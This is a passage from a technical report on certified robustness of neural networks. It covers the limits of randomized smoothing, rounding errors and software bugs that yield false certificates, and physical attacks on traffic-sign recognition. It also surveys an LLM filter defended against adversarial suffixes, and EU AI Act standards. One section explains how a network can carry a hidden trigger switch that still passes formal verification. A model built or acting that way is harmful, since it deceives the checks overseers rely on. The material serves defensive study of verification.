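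For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The unanimous vote with a radius of 1.91 certifies an ℓ∞ change of 0.0049, or about 1.3 grey levels. A radius of 1 certifies only two thirds of a grey level. Certifying the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require an R of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, an R that large would require a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

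Other kinds of noise do not remove the barrier. Greg Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues separately found in 2020 that for inputs of high dimension d, the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can usefully certify still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues pointed out that classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger pictures. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so a classifier that can tolerate σ = 0.5 at the smaller size can tolerate σ = 2 at the larger one. The ℓ2 radius is then four times as large, but so is √d, so in this calculation the extra pixels neither worsen nor improve the ℓ∞ certificate.

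On small pictures, the conversion can still give competitive results. For CIFAR-10, √d is only about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3 grey levels. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set at that ℓ2 radius, with 91.2% clean accuracy. MTL-IBP certified about the same share, 64.54%, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but its clean accuracy was 79.87%. The smoothed classifier benefited from earlier training on a much larger set of pictures. A smaller network without that training certified 63.8%, with 85.9% clean accuracy.

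For an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 rises to 1.74. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, the best smoothed classifier's certified accuracy had already fallen to 46.6% at radius 1.

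## What a certificate does not cover

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, but a product runs a program that only approximates that function. The differences come from rounding and software faults, which are mostly technical problems with known remedies. Attackers can also change inputs in ways the theorem does not cover. This limit is more fundamental because it remains even if the proof is flawless.

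### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, in a format called floating point, and round after nearly every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The order of such steps depends on the software and the chip. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the usual file formats for exchanging networks leave out most of these details. Its example is SoftSign, which some networks use in place of a ReLU. The function never decreases in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does with 32-bit numbers.

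Rounding errors can invalidate a certificate, as Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. When the network runs, its scores may differ slightly from those in the proof, and the program that computes the certificate may also make rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed a test picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the worst picture within the radius. They made random changes to that picture of less than a millionth per pixel to try to make the running network give a different answer. They tested five ways of running the same networks, all included in the widely used PyTorch software. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, including some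 with each of the five methods. A fast method of computing convolutions, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Those pictures were designed to be on the edge of robustness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacked ordinary models on unaltered test pictures. A linear classifier's certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so if rounding makes the computed radius even slightly too large, an adversarial example may exist inside it. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded for up to 23% of pictures with a linear classifier and up to 15% with a neural network. These tests also used ordinary rounded arithmetic to measure how much each picture had been changed. Fewer attacks succeeded under a stricter measurement, but some still did.

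Many of these violations are harmless in practice. A maker can safely rely on a computed radius that differs from the true one only in the thirteenth decimal place. But the error depends on the model and the data and can be much larger, so claiming a slightly smaller radius does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. They recommend calculating with intervals, as interval propagation does, and always rounding the bounds outwards. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding can remove the numerical error completely. In 2020, there was still little research on training such networks to be robust.

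### Networks designed to pass verification

Rounding is more dangerous when an attacker supplies the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a hidden switch from a few neurons. One neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. If the verifier adds the 1 before the huge numbers cancel, rounding removes it, and the switch appears permanently off. The running network adds the 1 last, so the switch works. MIPVerify missed the switch with all three solvers they tried, at every setting.

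Zombori and colleagues then attached the switch to a classifier of handwritten digits, where it turned on if the top left pixel was slightly brighter than black. The altered network passes verification exactly as the original does, but anyone who knows about the pixel can trigger whatever behaviour the designer built in. A single weight of 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, would look suspicious, but it can be replaced by a chain of weights averaging about 6.5 across 20 layers. Making tiny changes to all the network's weights disables this attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible. They warn that unsafe systems could pass an official certification scheme that relied on such verifiers.

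Careful bounds on the verifier's own rounding would not stop every attack of this kind. A designer can make the switch depend on the machine that will run the network, for example on the order in which its chip adds numbers. The network then works as expected in the verifier's idealised version and changes its answers only after deployment. To rule this out, the proof has to cover the deployed system's arithmetic.

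### Faults in the certifying software

Certifying programs can also contain ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, tested an earlier program by Leino and colleagues that computes certificates from Lipschitz constants. They took a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robust training, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. These changes cancel out, so the classifier's answers stay essentially the same. But a bug made the program compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small, and the program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the program had certified all 8,682.

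A second bug made the program certify, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. The program also had a design flaw. It used a method that approaches the answer from below to estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector. If the method stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that proves that code meets its specification. The new program calculates with exact fractions and computes an upper bound for each layer. On a robustly trained digit network, it certified 95.74% of the test pictures at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the old program's 95.76%. It needed more computation, taking 19 hours to compute the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network, but this only has to be done once, and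 each certificate afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

The specification still described a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray later tested how much this matters. On the ordinary robustly trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search among images with whole-number grey levels found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

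He then altered the digit network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding errors outweigh the small differences that decide the category. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found a picture within the radius that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates on a set of clothing pictures and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates.

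The remedy in Murray's study is to bound the rounding error over the whole radius and require a prediction's lead to exceed that bound as well. This method rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. A proof checker confirmed the mathematics, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

### Settling borderline cases

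Rounding also makes it hard to decide which verifier is right when two disagree. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both be correct, because one tool might prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the allowed region.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the input still gets full points, but the other tools lose none.

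The competition's organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds numbers, so a borderline case could come out differently on another machine. Standardising the software makes the results reproducible, which is enough to rank the tools fairly, but what matters for a product is the result on its own hardware.

### Changes outside a small radius

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that real attackers rarely have a reason to stay within a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker who only needs the system to make a mistake can try entirely new inputs until one causes an error.

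Changes that leave a picture easy to recognise can be far too large for current certificates to cover. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, randomized smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 1.91. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, brightening every colour value by 13 grey levels is a change of ℓ2 length about 20. Adding a sticker that covers 2% of the picture and changes the values there by half the full range is a change of about 27. A modest rotation can also change many pixel values at once. These limits matter less when an attacker has direct access to the digital file and has to avoid notice, as with the altered photographs that misled commercial chatbots.

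### Altered traffic signs on real cars

Stickers on traffic signs are the best-known example of a physical attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently misled one commercial car in realistic driving. The most extensive test since then suggests that such results are hard to reproduce on other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from top-selling brands in the United States. They designed stickers using publicly available AI models, as an attacker without access to the car's software would, to make the cars miss stop signs and speed limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the studies that introduced them.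 However, one attack worked every time against one function of a commercial system, although the original study of that attack had reported a success rate below 20%.

One likely reason for the low success rate is that once a commercial system detects a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed every time the car could detect it. Suppose a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each video frame, independently of the other frames. Over 30 frames, it has only about a 4% chance of hiding the sign in all of them. Some attacks had reported success rates of 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, even for attackers who knew the model.

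The same memory makes it easier to trick the car into registering a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fools the car in only 10% of frames, under the same assumptions it succeeds at least once in 96% of approaches, and one success is enough. Attack success rates measured on the recognition model alone can therefore be far higher or far lower than the rates for the whole system.

### What real attackers do

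*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from several industrial cases that attackers usually rely on simple tricks. For example, people who build fraudulent login pages may blur or crop a company's logo to get past a detector that compares images. Many security teams therefore give little priority to defences against calculated perturbations.

Reported attacks on AI products mostly use simple methods rather than small calculated changes, which is a good reason not to judge a product's security by its certified accuracy alone. This pattern is weaker evidence that small calculated changes are harmless, because successful attacks using them would be hard to notice and victims rarely publish details. Attackers also have little reason to use complicated methods while simple ones work. If makers block the simple methods, calculated attacks could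 become more attractive, especially against systems that accept digital files from anyone.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

Certificates exist for some of the changes that ordinary radii leave out. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends against stickers and other patches by masking parts of the picture. It positions the masks so that at least one completely hides any patch of a given size. If the classifier is right under every pair of masks, the procedure provably gives the right answer, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

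Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, adapted randomized smoothing to transformations such as rotation. A program can't test every angle, so they test many and bound how much the picture can change between neighbouring angles. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks*, hide random words in many copies of a text and take a vote among the resulting classifications. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete random parts of a program file before classifying it as harmless or malicious.

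Massena and colleagues certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Certifying each pixel separately is too pessimistic, because an attacker has to share one limited change among all of them. If the pixels have separate certified radii r₁, r₂ and so on, an attack of ℓ2 size ε can change a group of them only if

r₁² + r₂² + … ≤ ε²

Suppose the label of each pixel in a million-pixel picture has a certified radius of 0.001. At ε = 0.1, no label is certified individually, but at most 10,000 can change at once, so at least 99% will stay the same.

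| Work | Change covered | Test data | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Any square patch covering 2% of the picture | ImageNet | 62.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way | ImageNet | 30.4% |
| Massena and colleagues | Any change of ℓ2 size up to 0.1 | Street scenes | 81.80% of pixels |
| Zeng and colleagues | Changes to any five words | News articles | Over 50% |
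| Huang and colleagues | Inserting, deleting or replacing up to 128 bytes | Program files | 91% |

The figures can't be compared with one another because the tasks and the allowed changes differ so much. The patch result is probably the most useful in practice, because 2% of a picture is a realistic size for a sticker and the attacker may do anything within it. The radius for street scenes is tiny. In a colour picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 3.1 million colour values by one grey level each. At a radius of 0.17, the certified share of pixels falls to 77.34%.

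Massena and colleagues also tested a network that outlines polyps in images from inside the bowel. At a radius of 0.1, their certificate guarantees only that the network misses at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels. At 0.3, the limit is 87.1%. The attacks they tried on another dataset did less damage than the certified maximum, so the polyp network may be safer than these limits suggest, but the guarantee alone is too weak for a surgeon to rely on.

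A certificate covers only the kind of change it was proved for. Proof against a patch does not cover a rotation, or a patch on a rotated sign. To cover all realistic threats, a maker would have to list them and find a certificate for each one and for their combinations, but no certificate exists for many threats.

### Large language models

Very little is certified for large language models. In the 2026 competition, the leading verifier failed on more than a third of the questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. It is also hard to say what a proof should cover, because a chatbot can give many acceptable answers to one request, and an attacker can rephrase a request completely instead of changing a few words.

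Some certificates cover a narrower task. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure to protect a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past such a filter by adding apparently meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end. The procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20, and runs the filter on every version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was certified to detect more than 90% of the harmful test requests.

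If the extra tokens can be anywhere in a 100-token request, there are more than 10²⁰ versions to check. The certificate also covers only the filter's decision about requests it already recognises as harmful. It does not cover new phrasings that the filter misses, or what the chatbot writes after the filter lets a request through.

### New inputs and confident mistakes

Certificates for test pictures do not cover new ones. Brau and colleagues describe certified accuracy on a finite test set as an estimate of performance on the wider population. If a model has 60% certified accuracy on 1,000 test pictures, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. The estimate also depends on future pictures resembling the test set.

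A product can avoid this problem by certifying each input as it arrives, which a Lipschitz network can do in a single pass. The certificate is useful even if an attacker has already changed the input. Suppose the prediction for the received picture can't change within a radius of 0.5, and the attacker moved the picture by at most 0.5. The original picture is then within the certified radius, so the network would have given it the same label.

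Without the true labels, a certificate can cover only the stability of a product's predictions, not their correctness. Massena and colleagues, for example, certify how many pixels will keep their predicted category.

In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made smooth changes to a picture's colours and brightness that a person hardly notices but that are large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size. The changes moved the picture far into the region of a wrong category, so the classifier gave it the wrong label with a large certified radius. The certificate was valid, but a user who took the large radius as a sign that nobody had tampered with the picture would have been wrong.

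### One component of a product

Certificates can still help a system decide when to refuse an input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a small change cannot move a picture far past the decision boundary. A successful attack therefore gives the wrong category only a small lead, so the detector refuses any input whose top category leads by less than a threshold. If the Lipschitz bound is valid, the detector provably refuses every successful attack within the stated radius.

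For ordinary networks, the detector relies on local estimates of the Lipschitz constant. On one CIFAR-10 network, it refused every successful attack tested within the radius, but only 62% to 82% of these refusals had a formal guarantee. It can also refuse many harmless inputs. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one version refused 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarially training the underlying network reduced this to 32.2%.

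What happens after a refusal depends on the rest of the product. Zhang and colleagues suggest passing doubtful uploads to a human reviewer, asking for a second proof of identity, or bringing a car to a safe stop. Each option has drawbacks. For example, an attacker who wants to stop the car could succeed by causing a refusal.

The protection a certificate gives also depends on what happens before and after the network runs. A camera and a resizing program change the picture before the network receives it, so a limit on changes to the network's input doesn't translate directly into a limit on changes to a road sign. If the car remembers signs, a correct, certified detection in one frame is enough to defeat any attempt within the certified radius to hide the sign. To rule out detecting a sign that isn't there, the car would need a certificate for every frame.

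## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act regulates whole systems, including the sensors, databases and other software around a neural network. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as toys or medical devices, or is itself such a product. AI can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples.

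Article 15 contains the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples as a threat, but it does not specify a perturbation radius or a metric, and it does not mention proof.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text from before the 2026 amendment. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be consistent in all three throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't define "consistent" or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that a system could count as consistent if its scores vary little over time, though how little would depend on the context.

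Consistency is hard to apply to adversarial robustness. A model's measured accuracy under attack can fall when someone finds a better attack, even though the product has not changed. Certified accuracy on a fixed test set cannot fall this way, provided the proofs are sound.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Under Article 15(3), the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the maker tested the system, and any known circumstances that could lower it. None of these provisions specifies how to measure resistance to attacks.

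Paragraph 4 deals with accidents and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Makers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup systems. If a system keeps learning after its sale, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

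Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must include, "where appropriate", measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws", a term the Act does not explain.

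A single radius would be hard to write into a law with such a wide scope. A limit of eight grey levels makes sense for a photograph of a face but not for a CV or a loan application. Even for photographs, legislators would have to choose a norm and a picture size.

Paragraph 5 also covers more than prevention, since makers may have to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A certificate helps mainly with prevention, by ruling out small changes that would alter a prediction. A maker whose system detects suspicious pictures and passes them to an employee is also taking one of the listed measures, even if nobody can prove anything about the system's network.

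### Why attacks fall under cybersecurity

Nolte and colleagues interpret "robustness" in Article 15 of the Act as covering unintentional problems such as noise and changes in the data. They place resistance to adversarial examples under "cybersecurity", although machine-learning researchers call it "adversarial robustness".

The drafting history supports them. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds put resilience to attack under technical robustness, and a 2020 Commission white paper did much the same. The Commission's first draft of the Act then moved it to cybersecurity. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, still puts it under technical robustness.

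The split also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of cybersecurity includes accidental causes. This matters because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Such a certificate is an official document about a product and need not contain a mathematical proof.

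Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act's cybersecurity duty is slightly weaker than its robustness duty. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest the duties differ because makers can mostly control errors and faults but not the behaviour of outside attackers.

The wording alone gives this conclusion little support. "As resilient as possible" could be a concession to makers, since it requires no more than is possible, while "shall be resilient" has no such limit. But paragraph 5 goes on to require only solutions that are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and it does not mention organisational measures. Together, these points make the weaker reading plausible. Courts have not yet ruled on the question because the duty does not apply yet.

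Nolte and colleagues also give two reasons why the law cannot expect complex models to resist every attack. Nobody can foresee all possible attacks, and because attackers adapt, nobody can guarantee complete protection even against a known one. The second reason is too strong for certified defences, whose guarantee holds within the certified radius whatever the attacker does, though certificates do not help against unforeseen attacks.

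### How much protection is enough

Two other articles help determine what "appropriate" means. Article 8 requires makers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires them to maintain and update a risk management system. They identify the risks, choose measures, balance those measures against the Act's other requirements, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a system can comply even though some attacks may succeed.

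The phrase "generally acknowledged" suggests accepted good practice rather than the newest laboratory results. But accepted practice changes, and Nolte and colleagues point out that makers must regularly update the level of robustness they aim for. Certificates could therefore become part of what is appropriate for some products without a change to the law.

A maker could currently use Article 15 to argue against certificates at the larger radii, because the article also requires accuracy, and networks that can be certified at those radii are much less accurate. The argument is much weaker where certification reduces accuracy only slightly, as may be the case for small networks with few inputs.

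The choice of metric can also make a system look more robust than it is. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on disturbed data, where smaller is better. In the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues fell from 93.68% to 73.71% under attack at 8/255, a difference of 20.0 points. De Palma's certifiable network fell from 55.18% to 36.40%, a difference of 18.8 points. By this measure De Palma's network is more robust, although it is right about half as often under attack.

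The Act focuses on whole systems, but a certificate describes a single component. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring makers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. Certificates suit the first step. Combining the results is harder because a component with a weak score can be part of a strong system, or the reverse, as with the cars that remember road signs.

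### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, such as large language models that could cause harm on a wide scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

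Article 55 is more specific than Article 15 about the kind of evidence because it requires a form of testing, but it does not require proofs either. It also has no equivalent of Article 15's duty to withstand accidental errors. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" might be a lower standard than "appropriate", but note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use one word for both.

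If a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, the rules for both can apply. A CV-sorting product that uses a large language model must meet Article 15, whatever the model's provider has done under Article 55.

### From a general duty to a test

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the technical details to standards. For high-risk AI, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of one written for this purpose, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a maker who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Makers who don't follow it must show in another way that they meet those requirements.

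Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including CV sorting and credit scoring, makers do this check themselves. Biometric systems need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, unless the maker has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Products such as medical devices go through the assessment that their sector's law already requires.

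In practice, whether makers need robustness certificates will depend largely on the harmonised standards. If a standard accepts attack tests as sufficient evidence, a maker who runs them is presumed to comply without a mathematical proof of robustness. If the standard required proofs, makers could still use other evidence, but they would have to persuade an assessor or a national authority that it was as good.

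### The European drafts

Most of the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The table shows the status in early December 2026 of the documents most relevant to Article 15.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
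| EN 18286 | Quality management in the maker's organisation | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, with German consultation closed in November 2026 |
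| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks | Published international standard, not harmonised |

The only harmonised standard so far concerns how a maker organises its work, so no maker can yet rely on the presumption of conformity for the robustness or cybersecurity of the system itself.

The robustness standard has gone back to an earlier stage. It began as part of a draft called "Accuracy and robustness", numbered prEN 18229-2. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for that draft, shows a comment period that ended on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed transparency under that number instead. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, records robustness as a new project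 that began on 4 August 2026 and gives the same starting date for accuracy. It is too early to say what the robustness standard will require. If it follows the division that Nolte and colleagues describe, it will mostly concern accidental failures.

The cybersecurity draft is more important for adversarial examples. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but it gives no figure for "small". A separate definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so it also includes larger changes such as stickers.

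The draft's table of contents suggests how the process would work. A company whose system scores scanned handwritten exams, for example, would first describe the circumstances, such as whether students can edit the scans before submitting them. It would then identify the system's vulnerabilities, the threats and the relevant risks, and choose measures to address them. Next, it would select relevant attacks, state what the attacker knows about the model, run the tests and compare the results with acceptance criteria. Finally, it would document the measures and the tests.

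No heading in the draft mentions proofs or formal verification. The introduction states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks and that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. It also allows a maker to replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the maker justifies this in the technical documentation. A general requirement for certificates would fit poorly with these principles, though a maker could presumably offer a certificate as evidence.

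How strict the tests will be depends largely on the acceptance criteria. The draft promises objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate, but objective criteria can still be easy to meet. For example, a product might only have to withstand one standard set of attacks, and the "dummy category" defence did well on such a set while remaining vulnerable to a better attack. A test in which experts design new attacks for the product would be much more demanding, but its result would depend more on who ran it.

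iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Publication alone would not create the presumption, because the reference must also appear in the Official Journal. For the quality management standard, this happened in October 2026, although Luxembourg's data sheet had already listed it as published in July.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to temporarily let a draft standard skip the final formal vote if its consultation result is positive. Comments from the consultation are then used for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, anyone who asked in 2026 for stricter or looser testing may have to wait for the second edition.

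Outsiders also find the drafts hard to follow. DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the cybersecurity draft. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

### An international standard for proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the document in the table that deals directly with proofs. Genorma's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, gives its scope as how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties" of neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking that a system has a stated property. They include the verifiers described earlier.

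The standard is a guide for people who have decided to use such methods. It does not require makers to use them, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The first review of a proposal to adopt it as a European standard closed in January 2023, but Luxembourg's July 2026 list of the main European AI standards, published or in preparation, does not include the standard.

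The international standard could still influence how people interpret the Act. Its publication is some evidence that experts regard formal methods as an established way to assess neural networks, and so that these methods belong to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". But a guide to a technique does not show that the technique works for every product. The same series includes a draft on statistical methods, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026), so proofs are only one of the approaches the international committee recognises.

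None of these documents requires a maker to prove that a prediction is stable. The robustness standard could eventually require such a proof, but the current cybersecurity draft suggests that testing will be required instead.

### The new timetable

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because of the missing standards. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

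According to the European Parliament briefing, the two groups of high-risk systems now have these dates:

| Systems | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as CV sorting and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as planned, makers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months to apply it. They will have even less time to rely on the presumption of conformity, which starts only once the EU publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards would not postpone the duties unless the EU changed the law again.

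The amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Article 15 applies directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A. For products under Section B, which include aircraft and cars, the requirements have to be introduced through each sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide, quotes the reason for the move, which was that applying the Machinery Regulation together with the AI Act "might lead to overlaps".

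A factory robot might use a camera and a neural network to stop when a person comes near. Before the amendment, its maker would have had to meet Article 15 directly, including the clause on adversarial examples. Now the evidence the maker must supply about attacks on the camera's images depends on the rules for machinery.

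## How aviation, medical and vehicle regulators treat robustness evidence

Aircraft and cars also fall under Section B, so aviation and vehicle law will determine what their makers have to show about attacks. Aviation comes closest to requiring mathematical proofs. Its engineers normally trace each line of flight software to a written requirement and run tests that exercise the whole program. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that neither practice works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and tests can easily exercise the whole network without revealing unwanted behaviour.

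### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it when assessing individual projects.

EASA separates stability, which concerns the fluctuations engineers expect in normal operation, such as sensor noise, from robustness. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as snow or fog, inputs unlike those the network was designed for, and "adversarial" test cases. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the summary of a research project for EASA, notes that other documents, such as the ISO/IEC standards, can define robustness differently. A certificate for a small radius is mainly evidence of what EASA calls stability, although it covers deliberate as well as accidental changes.

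EASA considers formal methods a promising way to show robustness, but says they currently seem limited to "local evaluations", meaning checks around one input at a time. It also suggests a more modest use, in which a maker runs a verifier to search for inputs that fool the network, adds them to the training data and retrains it. This would probably make the network more robust, but it would not prove anything about the retrained version.

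EASA's firmest wording about formal methods concerns the step after training, when engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's own computer. EASA expects that makers will need specific methods, such as formal methods, to show that the conversion has not damaged the network's properties. This is sensible because rounding can cause false proofs. One optimisation EASA allows at this stage, Winograd convolution, was behind many of the false proofs that Jia and Rinard found.

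Makers must also show that their checks cover the operational design domain, the full range of conditions they designed the system for. For accuracy and similar performance measures, EASA asks them to cover every pair of conditions. If a landing camera's domain has ten conditions, such as cloud cover and sun height, each with five levels, the maker has to cover 1,125 pairings, although all ten conditions together can combine in about 9.8 million ways. Such a check could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide.

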